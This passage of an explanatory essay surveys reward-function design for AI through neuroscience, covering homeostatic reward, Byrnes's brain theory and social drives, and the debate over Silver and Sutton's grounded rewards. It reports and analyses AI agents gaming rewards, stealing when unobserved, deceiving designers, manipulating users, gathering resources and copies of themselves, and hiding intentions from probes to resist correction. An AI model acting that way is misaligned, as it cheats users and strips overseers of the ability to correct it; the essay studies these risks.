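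More training on similar scenes would not help. A more capable learner could do worse, because it might form the concept "whatever sets off the detector", which always agrees with the detector. Before letting a learned concept replace the detector, designers would need to test the candidates on scenes where they give different answers, such as a person seen from behind or an empty room with a portrait.

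Over many generations, natural selection removed detectors that often led chicks to the wrong object, but a designer's first detector has not gone through this selection. The analogy is also weak because imprinting makes a chick stay close to its mother for its own protection and gives it no concern for her welfare. An AI that had correctly identified people would still need a reward for treating them well, and human social drives are a closer model for that reward.

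### Reward as a fall in need

Animals keep variables such as temperature, water and blood sugar within narrow limits, a process called homeostasis, and they can learn to correct a disturbance before it happens. In one experiment, researchers gave rats a distinctive cue each day and then injected them with ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the researchers gave the cue without the ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal.

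Keramati and Gutkin (2011), in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation*, proposed a reward function that leads an agent to learn such behaviour. Let $H = (h_1, \dots, h_N)$ be the agent's internal state and $H^*$ its set point, the ideal value of each variable. The drive $D$ measures the distance between them:

$$D(H) = \left(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n\right)^{1/m}$$

With $m = n = 2$ this is ordinary straight-line distance. The reward for a step is the fall in drive, $r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$.

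Suppose an agent's only variable is energy, its set point is 100 units and it currently has 60.

| Meal | Energy afterwards | Distance from set point | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| 40 | 100 | 0 | 40 |
| 60 | 120 | 20 | 20 |
| 80 | 140 | 40 | 0 |
| 100 | 160 | 60 | −20 |

Under this reward function, the best meal is 40 units of food, and an agent already at its set point loses reward if it eats anything. A reward of 1 per unit of food would instead make the largest meal best.

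With several variables, one need also reduces the reward for meeting another. If the agent lacks 40 units of energy and 30 of water, its drive is $\sqrt{40^2 + 30^2} = 50$. A meal that restores the 40 units of energy lowers the drive to 30, for a reward of 20. The same meal would earn 40 if the agent weren't thirsty. An agent with this reward therefore can't make up for severe thirst by eating more.

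Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, prove that maximising this reward is the same as staying close to the set point. Write $D_t$ for the drive at time $t$, and consider paths that end at the set point. The discounted sum of rewards is

$$(D_0 - D_1) + \gamma(D_1 - D_2) + \gamma^2(D_2 - D_3) + \dots$$

Collecting the terms in each $D_t$ gives

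$$D_0 - (1-\gamma)\,(D_1 + \gamma D_2 + \gamma^2 D_3 + \dots)$$

The agent can't change $D_0$, its drive at the start. The last bracket is the discounted sum of deviations, and $1-\gamma$ is positive when $\gamma$ is below 1. The policy that maximizes discounted reward therefore minimizes the discounted sum of deviations.

This reward looks like potential-based shaping with $-D$ as the potential function, but it omits the factor $\gamma$ that keeps shaping from changing the optimal policy. With that $\gamma$, the discounted rewards would sum to $D_0$ whatever the agent did, so it would have no reason to eat. Omitting $\gamma$ adds a penalty of $(1-\gamma)D$ for every step away from the set point, and the agent's actual goal is to minimize this penalty.

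Discounting also prevents an exploit in which the agent makes itself hungry to earn reward by eating. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent at its set point that lets its energy fall by 3 units loses 3 units of reward, and regaining them by eating one step later is worth only 2.7. Without discounting, the loss and the gain would cancel, and the agent would be indifferent between staying healthy and repeatedly starving itself.

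Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that started 30 units from its set point and moved one unit at a time. In a million steps, it never went more than 40 units from the set point, even without being told which states were dangerous. It learned from small losses before it could reach large ones. An agent would have no small losses to learn from in a world where a single action, such as stepping off a roof, can be fatal.

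The theory has since led to work on artificial agents. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) notes that the theory can model behaviour ranging from consuming different resources to avoiding risk. Here risk aversion comes from the shape of the reward, whereas in Niv's bees it came from the learning rule. If drive is the square of the deviation, an agent that is always 2 units off has a drive of 4 at every step, while one that is 4 units off half the time and on target the other half has an average drive of 8.

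Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the same reward could let robots meet several needs without an externally defined one. They cite simulations in which an agent that had to reach food learned to move its whole body without being rewarded for walking. The paper is a perspective with no experimental test, so it doesn't establish that agents with bounded goals are safer than others.

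A set point limits how much energy the agent seeks, but not how much effort it puts into securing that energy. If the power supply is unreliable, an agent with this reward may gain by hoarding batteries or guarding a charging point, for the same reason that the rats warmed themselves in advance. A robot that values a full battery as an end in itself also has a goal that can conflict with its users' instructions. That particular conflict doesn't arise if the robot recharges only to carry out an assigned task.

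Another weakness is that the agent has to estimate its needs. In one study, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount directly to the stomach, even though both relieved thirst. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain calculates reward from taste, before digestion has any effect. Taste is then a proxy for nutrition, so saccharin is rewarding because it tastes sweet, even though it supplies no energy.

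They model very tasty food by adding a bonus $T$ to the reward. If drive is the squared deviation and each meal supplies $K$ units, the agent behaves as though its set point were higher by

$$\frac{T}{2K}$$

With meals of 5 units, a bonus of 20 raises the effective set point by 2 units, and a bonus of 200 by 20. A designer who adds a small bonus for each successful recharge would therefore make the robot overcharge. The theory also covers only rewards that have a set point. Keramati and Gutkin leave social rewards and the appeal of novelty to later work, and acknowledge that a parent may sacrifice its own stability for its young.

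### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

In the bee's rule, each colour has one learned value, and only new experience can change it. An experiment that Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge published in 2013 suggests that rats aren't limited in this way. Steve Byrnes, who studies how AI might resemble the brain, describes it in an Alignment Forum post. The rats had always had enough salt. Whenever a lever appeared in their cage, a device squirted extremely salty water into their mouths. They learned to avoid the lever, and one stayed pressed against the opposite wall.

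The researchers then injected the rats with two chemicals that made them feel severely deprived of salt. When the lever next appeared, without any salt water, the rats went straight to it and gnawed it. They had never been short of salt before and had never found such a salty taste pleasant, so no past reward could have taught them to approach the lever.

Suppose a rat's set point for salt is 10 units, it has 10, and a squirt adds 8. The homeostatic formula gives the squirt a reward of −8. If the injection makes the rat's level seem to be 2, the same squirt would have a reward of +8. An agent that had stored only a value of −8 for the lever would keep avoiding it until it tried the lever again. Including salt level in the state, as the hungry-thirsty agent did with hunger and thirst, would not help immediately either, because a table contains no learned values for a state the agent has never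 been in.

The agent needs to store what the lever predicts and to work out how good that is from its current condition:

$$V(\text{lever}, H) = \sum_o P(o \mid \text{lever})\,\big[D(H) - D(H + K_o)\big]$$

Here $o$ is a possible outcome and $K_o$ is its effect on the body. The first factor comes from experience, and the second uses the current state. One version of Keramati and Gutkin's model works this way, learning to predict outcomes and then calculating their reward.

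Byrnes doubts that a rat's brain can run its whole reward system on imagined events, because that system involves hormones, thousands of pain receptors and millions of neurons. He suggests that one part of the brain learns which patterns of activity in another part usually come before a salty taste. When those patterns appear and the body lacks salt, an innate circuit rewards the rat for starting to think of salt. If the rat stops thinking of salt, it loses that reward, so it gains nothing by repeatedly thinking of salt without going to get it.

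An AI equivalent would be a module that learns to recognise certain concepts in an agent's internal activity and rewards the agent for plans involving them. Byrnes raises this possibility without endorsing it. In 2024 he marked his post as deprecated because it contained many mistakes, so his account of the mechanism is at best a conjecture. The evidence for the behaviour seems stronger, since nearly all the rats changed at once and the experiment included control rats and control levers.

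Artificial agents have a simpler option, because their reward function is often a short program that a planner can run on imagined outcomes. If a designer corrects the reward function, the agent's plans can change immediately, without new experience to correct stored values. But the planner depends on accurate predictions, and a mistaken change to the reward function will alter its plans just as quickly.

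Byrnes had described the rats as a case where the genome successfully installed a goal, seeking salt when deprived of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected that evolution selected only for the spread of genes, a concept that rats don't have. He said that evolution instead produced complicated machinery, which looks like a simple goal to people because they share much of it. Byrnes replied that he was comparing the designer to the genome, which builds the reward system, not to evolution. His comparison suits a designer who writes a reward function by hand. Yudkowsky's warning applies more directly when a search produces the agent, because the agent may then have goals that nobody wrote.

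### Legs that learned without a head

Adrian Horridge found that some learning from punishment doesn't require a brain. He removed the heads of cockroaches and locusts, then connected two legs from different animals to an electrical circuit. When the first leg extended far enough to touch a salt solution, it completed the circuit and both legs received a shock, whatever the position of the second leg. Bending the first leg ended the shock for both.

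Horridge then tested each leg separately. The first leg bent far enough to avoid the shock significantly more often than the second. Later studies found that the nerve cord along the insect's underside, or even a single isolated cluster of nerve cells, is enough to learn and remember the response.

The bee's update rule could reproduce this result with two stored numbers, the values of the extended and bent leg positions. Each shock would count as a reward of −1 for the leg's current position. The first leg would come to prefer bending because only its extended position would lose value. For the second leg, shocks would lower both values about equally and create no preference. A program this small would be enough for a robot leg to learn to avoid a hot surface.

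Psychologists would call this reinforcement in the broad sense that an animal's responses change with their consequences. Some researchers reserve "reinforcement learning" for algorithms that maximise a discounted sum of future rewards. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the leg was estimating such a sum, since it only had to learn which position brought the next shock.

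## Human innate drives as a model for reward functions

The human reward function includes social drives as well as hunger and thirst. For example, people enjoy seeing a friend happy and hate being despised. Some researchers hope that a reward function modelled on these drives could make an artificial agent care about people. Nobody yet knows how the drives work, so the proposal relies on a partly tested theory of the brain and on disputed arguments about what agents learn from rewards.

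### A learning part and a steering part

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Steve Byrnes divides the brain into a larger "learning subsystem" and a smaller "steering subsystem". The learning subsystem includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. It starts life with random connections and learns from experience. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and genes specify its circuits in detail. It controls reflexes and contains the innate drives, which play the role of a reward function. These drives make pain bad, for example, and eating good for a hungry animal.

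*The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay in Asterisk magazine, argues that AI researchers should study the steering part of the brain. They have largely mastered network design and learning rules, but have explored training signals much less. Survival or offspring couldn't serve as the reward in evolution, because an animal would be dead before it learned anything. Evolution instead built in earlier rewards for things such as warmth, play and exploration. These resemble shaping rewards, though they aren't guaranteed to preserve the best policy for leaving descendants. The essay suggests that different rewards explain why people learn social deception and squirrels learn to bury nuts, even though the learning parts of their brains are built similarly.

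### Evidence from cell types

Some evidence for the division comes from counting types of neuron. In 2023, several teams published atlases of the mouse brain that sorted its cells by which genes were active in them. In these atlases, deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem showed the greatest variety. Many neuroscientists had expected the cortex to have the most, and one had estimated that it might contain 1,000 types.

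*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), a preprint, explains this with the two-part theory. A general-purpose learner can grow by repeating the same modules, much as engineers enlarge a neural network without writing new code. A collection of innate rules can't grow this way, because each rule needs its own inputs, outputs and wiring. The preprint proposes that the number of cell types $T$ grows with the number of neurons $N$ as

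$$T \propto N^a$$

with $a$ below 1 in the learning part and above 1 in the steering part. If $a$ were 0.2, ten times as many neurons would come with only 1.6 times as many types. If it were 1.2, they would come with 16 times as many.

However, the variety of cell types may have little to do with reward. The preprint's example is swallowing, in which a brainstem circuit coordinates dozens of muscles with breathing. A brain could need thousands of cell types for such reflexes and still have a simple reward function. The boundary between the two parts of the brain is also unclear. The preprint counts the thalamus among the most varied regions but assigns it to neither part, and it acknowledges that puberty, body fat and social rank can change the steering circuits. It has not been peer reviewed. It also credits Byrnes with inspiring the idea and helping with the writing, so it isn't independent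 support for his theory.

Experiments that stimulate the steering part provide more direct evidence. In rodents, activating particular groups of cells can produce thirst, itch, nausea or a state like social isolation. The preprint also cites case studies of patients who felt despair or shame, or became extremely generous, when doctors stimulated the midbrain or hypothalamus. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has identified hypothalamic circuits in mice that make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact afterwards. These results show that innate circuits can produce social motives, but not how the circuits recognise a friend or an insult.

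### Why a penalty for theft may teach stealth

Byrnes thinks recognition matters because of a weakness in the usual kind of reward function, which he calls "behaviourist". A behaviourist reward function depends only on the agent's outward actions and their effects. Nearly all the rewards in the earlier cases are of this kind, apart from some exploration bonuses.

Suppose a stolen object is worth 1 to an agent, and the designer subtracts 10 for theft. The program can only subtract the 10 when it detects the theft. If it detects half of all thefts, stealing has an expected reward of $1 - 0.5 \times 10 = -4$, so the agent learns not to steal. If the agent finds a method with a 5% risk of detection, the expected reward is $1 - 0.05 \times 10 = +0.5$, which is more than the 0 it gets for not stealing. The designer meant to penalize theft, but the program computes the same rewards as one designed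 to penalize getting caught.

Byrnes then argues that successful thefts weaken any general aversion to stealing that the agent had picked up earlier. The agent comes to favour other behaviour that its designers can't see, such as deceiving them. A sufficiently capable agent would cooperate whenever someone might be watching and misbehave when nobody was. Better detection doesn't remove the problem, because theft still has a positive expected reward whenever the risk of being caught is below 10%.

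The arithmetic is sound, but the later steps are predictions about how agents generalise. An agent that never tries an undetectable theft is never rewarded for it. More optimistic researchers disagree with Byrnes mainly about whether capable agents would discover such opportunities and what they would learn from them.

### Rewards that respond to thoughts

People can receive a reward just by thinking. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes describes someone who realises that a confusing remark an important person made an hour earlier was a compliment. The pleasure comes with the realisation, although nothing in the outside world has changed.

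The genes can't specify the concept of a compliment or of a respected colleague, because each brain learns these concepts in its own way. Byrnes proposes that the brain solves this with circuits he calls thought assessors, which learn to predict the steering part's signals from activity in the learning part. If $s$ is an innate signal and $z_1, z_2, \dots$ are learned features, an assessor could compute a prediction $\hat s$ and correct its weights after each experience:

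$$\hat s = \sum_i w_i z_i, \qquad \Delta w_i = \eta\,(s - \hat s)\,z_i$$

This is the same kind of correction as the bee's rule, but here the prediction can itself trigger a reward.

Byrnes illustrates the advantage with a spider. The genes can build a detector for a spider in view, but not for one that a person only believes is nearby. If the detector gives a reward of −1 whenever a spider is visible, someone who shuts their eyes gets a reward of 0. The hidden spider may still feel bad at first because it resembles the visible one, but ordinary learning gradually corrects this, and the person learns that shutting their eyes solves the problem.

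Suppose an assessor predicts the detector's signal from two features, the sight of a spider and the idea of one. If both are always active together during training, each gets a weight of 0.5. When the person shuts their eyes, the idea remains active and the assessor still outputs 0.5. If the reward depends on the assessor, the person gets a reward of −0.5 until they believe the spider has gone. Byrnes calls this generalisation "upstream" of the reward because it changes the reward itself. Ordinary generalisation changes only what the agent expects, and experience can undo that.

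But the assessor also learns. If the detector corrected it every time the person shut their eyes, the weight on the idea of a spider would fall to zero and the advantage would disappear. Byrnes supposes that the steering part sometimes accepts the assessor's output as true, which leaves no error to correct. An engineer copying the design would have to decide when the steering part should do this. It would have to happen often enough that the agent doesn't learn to shut its eyes, but not so often that its false fears go uncorrected.

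The Asterisk essay's best evidence that brains compute rewards from learned content comes from songbirds. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times, while dopamine neurons signal whether each note came closer to the memorised song or further from it. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each connected to its own part of the fly's learning centre, which suggests that brains can train many assessors separately.

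Neither result shows that thought assessors produce human social feelings. The essay itself describes the theory as far from validated in its details.

An artificial version could make the reward depend on a probe of the agent's internal activity. This design would share a weakness with human drives, because the agent might learn to think in ways that the probe doesn't recognise. OpenAI's penalised model similarly learned to hide its intentions.

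### Sympathy, approval and looking away

Byrnes proposes that one circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem produces four kinds of social reward. The kind a person feels depends on whether they see the other person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether the other person is thinking about them.

| | The other person is thinking of something else | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
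| Friend or someone I admire | Sympathy: I want them to be happy | Approval: I want them to think well of me |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude: I enjoy their suffering | Provocation: I want to pick a fight |

The circuit is a hypothesis. As far as Byrnes knows, nobody has found the groups of neurons that would represent friend and enemy.

His account of sympathy amounts roughly to

$$r = g\,f\,a\,\hat u$$

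Here $g$ is 1 if I see the other as a person and 0 if I don't, and $f$ ranges from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend. The variable $a$ is how important the person seems to me, and $\hat u$ is how well they seem to be doing. Suppose a friend is in severe pain, with $\hat u = -10$ and $a = 0.5$. My reward is −5. If I help until $\hat u$ is −4, my reward rises to −2. But if I look away and think about something else, it rises to 0. If I persuade myself that my friend is really an enemy, with $f = -0.5$, their pain gives me a reward of +2.5.

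All four quantities are my own impressions, so I can change my reward without helping anyone. Byrnes uses this to explain why people avoid news of suffering, dehumanise its victims or convince themselves that the victims are fine. People can also feel sympathy for the wrong things, such as teddy bears. For him, the puzzle is why anyone pays attention to a suffering friend at all. He suggests that approval is part of the reason, because people like to imagine that others would admire their compassion. Love may also contribute, as may anxiety, which makes it hard to look away.

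Imagined approval could also give the thief in the theft example a reason not to steal even when nobody is watching. People often feel a little pride or shame just from picturing how someone they admire would see them. If imagining a friend's disapproval lowers the thief's reward by 2 whether or not anyone finds out, a theft with a 5% risk of detection has an expected reward of $1 - 0.5 - 2 = -1.5$.

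People learn different things from the approval drive depending on whom they admire. In Byrnes's example, someone whose friends like baggy jeans feels proud to wear them. Someone who admired thieves might likewise feel proud to steal. An AI with a perfect copy of this drive could therefore end up seeking the approval of other AIs and ignoring people.

The drives also have to balance one another. Sympathy alone would favour slipping a harmless antidepressant into an unhappy person's drink. The drive for approval works against this, because the person would object. A designer would need both drives at suitable strengths, and Byrnes expects finding those strengths to take trial and error.

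### The Era of Experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) suggest a way to design rewards without copying the brain. They expect future agents to learn mainly from long streams of their own experience and less from human text. They would replace most human judgements of an agent's proposed actions with "grounded" rewards, which measure what happens after the agent acts.

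An expert who rates a cake recipe before anyone has baked it can't reward a good idea they don't appreciate. A grounded reward would come from people who ate the cake. Similarly, a health assistant could learn from heart rate and sleep, a language tutor from exam results, and a materials scientist from the measured strength of a new material.

Any one such measure would be a poor goal for a general assistant. The proposed reward function is therefore a neural network that selects and combines measures to suit the user's request. A simple version would be a weighted sum of measured signals $x_i$:

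$$r_\theta = \theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2 + \dots + \theta_n x_n$$

The agent learns to maximise $r_\theta$, while an outer process adjusts the weights $\theta$ to increase the user's reported satisfaction. This has the structure of the optimal reward problem, with satisfaction as the fitness function.

Suppose someone asks an assistant to help them get fitter, and the reward initially gives equal weight to steps and sleep. After a month they are walking much more but tell the assistant they feel exhausted. The outer process then lowers the weight on steps and raises the weight on sleep. A few complaints like this can redirect a large amount of independent learning, without the user having to foresee the problem or write a formula.

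The strongest part of Silver and Sutton's proposal is that the reward keeps changing. Marklund and colleagues' theorem about catastrophic proxies assumed a fixed reward, and they saw more promise in one that keeps adapting. Silver and Sutton argue that if an agent told to make paperclips began to cause distress, the reward could change long before the agent used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people revise a target once they see others gaming it. They also accept that long-running, independent agents would give people fewer chances to intervene, and write that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

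Physics World describes the aim as an AI that learns "like a baby exploring its world". A baby is born with a reward function that evolved over a very long time, whereas Silver and Sutton's agent would have only heart rates, exam results and user feedback as reward signals.

### Byrnes's criticism

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes agrees that agents which learn from experience will probably outperform language models, but he objects to the proposed reward. He first argues that an agent could game each signal. It could raise a step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise. An agent pursuing high Spanish marks in five years could bribe the examiner. It might also accumulate money and copies of itself in case they became useful.

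User feedback doesn't obviously fix this, because a powerful agent could force or manipulate the user into giving good feedback. The outer process only chooses among the rewards that the formula allows. If there are 100 weights and every combination of them would make a powerful agent dangerous (Byrnes calls this "a 100-dimensional snake pit"), no method of choosing the weights can help.

Byrnes's second point is that developers' current way of correcting rewards would stop working once an agent could anticipate the correction and plan around it, for example by hiding its intentions. Developers now train an agent, notice what it does wrong, switch it off and change the reward. Byrnes expects this to keep working for a while and to produce impressive and profitable systems, so earlier success would give little warning of the failure.

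Rewarding only short-term results would reduce the motive to gather power, but it would also sacrifice the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. Byrnes agrees with them that advanced AI will probably need long-term goals, though he regrets it.

Sutton replied on X in April 2025. Another reader argued in the comments under the essay that companies would have to solve much of the problem just to build a useful agent, because one that games its rewards would produce fake research and broken software. Byrnes answered that a person could hold a reward button and press it only after checking the results. An agent trained this way could earn a billion dollars honestly while it was unable to seize the button, but its success would not show its developers what it would do if it could.

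The "snake pit" argument depends on every available reward being dangerous. Byrnes supports this with examples and an offer to find the flaw in any reward someone writes down. These don't prove the claim, although the theorem by Skalse and colleagues makes it plausible that any simple formula will conflict with something people want. Both sides expect that feedback will correct weak agents, but they disagree about whether it can produce a good enough reward before agents can resist correction. Silver and Sutton give no reason to expect that it will, and they don't specify a reward function in enough detail to test.

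### When reward is not the goal

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope question an assumption behind much of this dispute, that a capable agent will try to maximise its reward. Turner's *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) starts from what reward does inside a learning algorithm. In a standard method called policy gradient, an agent with parameters $\theta$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ and receives reward $r$. The algorithm then changes the parameters by

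$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. A positive reward makes the action more likely in similar situations, and it strengthens whatever internal processes led to it. The reward sets the direction and size of the change. The trained network doesn't have to contain any representation of reward, let alone want it.

Turner and Pope applied this idea to people in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). A baby's innate circuits respond to sugar, so if the baby happens to drink some juice, the reward strengthens the processes that led it to reach for the cup. Later the child may plan ahead to get juice, but it wants the juice itself rather than activity in a reward circuit. On this account, adults have many such learned values, each active in certain situations, including some about things that no innate circuit can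 detect, such as the welfare of future generations.

If this is right, a rough reward might be enough, as long as it is accurate in the situations that form the agent's values. The agent may then protect those values itself. Someone who loves their family may refuse an addictive drug because they foresee its effects, even though taking it would give them a larger reward. The theorem about hackable proxies compares the returns of all possible policies, but an agent with good values might never look for harmful policies.

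Byrnes uses the same drug example to make the opposite point. The person's learned values have overridden the reward function, and some people go further and take medicine that stops alcohol or opioids from being rewarding. This seems admirable from the person's side, but to the reward function's designer it would look like an agent tampering with its own training.

Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy needs no special drive, because an agent that has learned to dislike its own pain might react the same way to similar signs of pain in others. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes replies that brains easily learn different feelings about similar things, such as tofu and feta. If another person's pain brings an agent no punishment, he argues, the agent will come to treat it differently from its own pain as it keeps learning.

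### How far a rough reward can go

Humans have an upbringing as well as innate drives. A child spends years among people who care for it, correct it and are much more powerful than it is. An agent trained on heart rates and exam results would have a rough reward signal but no such upbringing. Byrnes thinks that culture alone isn't enough either. He estimates that more than 95% of people have social drives that make them value others for their own sake. He also cites reports that attempts to teach empathy to sociopaths mainly made them better at faking it. Those reports are anecdotal, but they count against the idea that a good environment can replace a missing drive.

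Language models learn to imitate human text before any reinforcement learning, and this may substitute for an upbringing. Byrnes accepts that their apparent kindness is some evidence of real good behaviour, because they inherit human habits. The case for optimism is therefore stronger for these models than for an agent that learns everything from experience.

Human innate drives produce schadenfreude and dehumanisation as well as sympathy, and they can fail when the environment changes. The *Cellular Scaling Laws* preprint gives the example of caribou, which time their migration by the length of the day, while the plants they eat respond to temperature. As the climate warms, the animals arrive at the wrong time. In people, drives for rich food and social approval now contribute to obesity and addiction. An AI with human-like drives would greatly change its own environment, so it might soon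 face conditions its designers had never tested.

Turner's argument partly eases the worry that maximising any single number eventually goes wrong, because an agent that doesn't seek reward has no reason to look for the extreme policies that maximise it. But training still reinforces whatever earns more reward, so whether the agent learns such policies depends on how much it explores. Suppose an agent with an early aversion to stealing tries an undetectable theft once in a million episodes. Over 100,000 episodes, there is about a 90% chance that it never does so and keeps its aversion. If it tries once in a thousand episodes, it will steal about 100 times and may well learn that undetected theft earns reward.

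An agent that can plan might not need to try stealing to learn that a theft would go unnoticed, because it could work that out in advance. Whether it then steals depends on what it values. Turner and Pope expect the agent's early aversion to stealing to influence its plan. Byrnes expects a learned aversion to fade unless the reward keeps supporting it, so he wants a drive that still applies when nobody is watching.

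### Evidence that could decide

The 2026 results on inoculation prompting are relevant to the claim that reward strengthens whatever led to it. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, the tests rewarded the same exploits with and without the line added to the prompt, but other misconduct increased only without it. The reward alone therefore doesn't explain what the model learned, which fits Turner and Pope's account. The evidence is weak because Golechha and colleagues didn't find the same benefit and all these models had already learned from human text.

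Agents without that background would be a better test of Byrnes's prediction. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* describes Silver's company as scaling up reinforcement learning without pre-training or human data. If its agents remained considerate when selfishness would go undetected, Byrnes's argument would look much weaker. Good behaviour under observation would be little evidence against his argument, because he predicts that too.

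Researchers could study the question more safely in a small simulated world where theft is penalized only if someone sees it. They could vary how much the agents explore and how far ahead they plan, then give each agent a new opportunity to steal with no chance of being seen. The optimistic view would gain support if the early aversion to theft survived in the most capable agents, and Byrnes's view would gain support if it faded as agents improved. Researchers could also give a second group a reward that depends in part on a probe of the agents' internal activity. They could then check whether these agents still refused to steal after long training or had learned to plan thefts in a form the probe missed.

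To test the brain theory, neuroscientists could look for the proposed friend and enemy neurons and check whether thinking about an absent companion activates the same circuits as seeing one. The Asterisk essay also suggests comparing the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts. It estimates that a proper test would require very large brain-mapping projects and take more than a few years. It also warns that even a complete understanding of how the human brain is steered might not carry over to a superintelligent machine.
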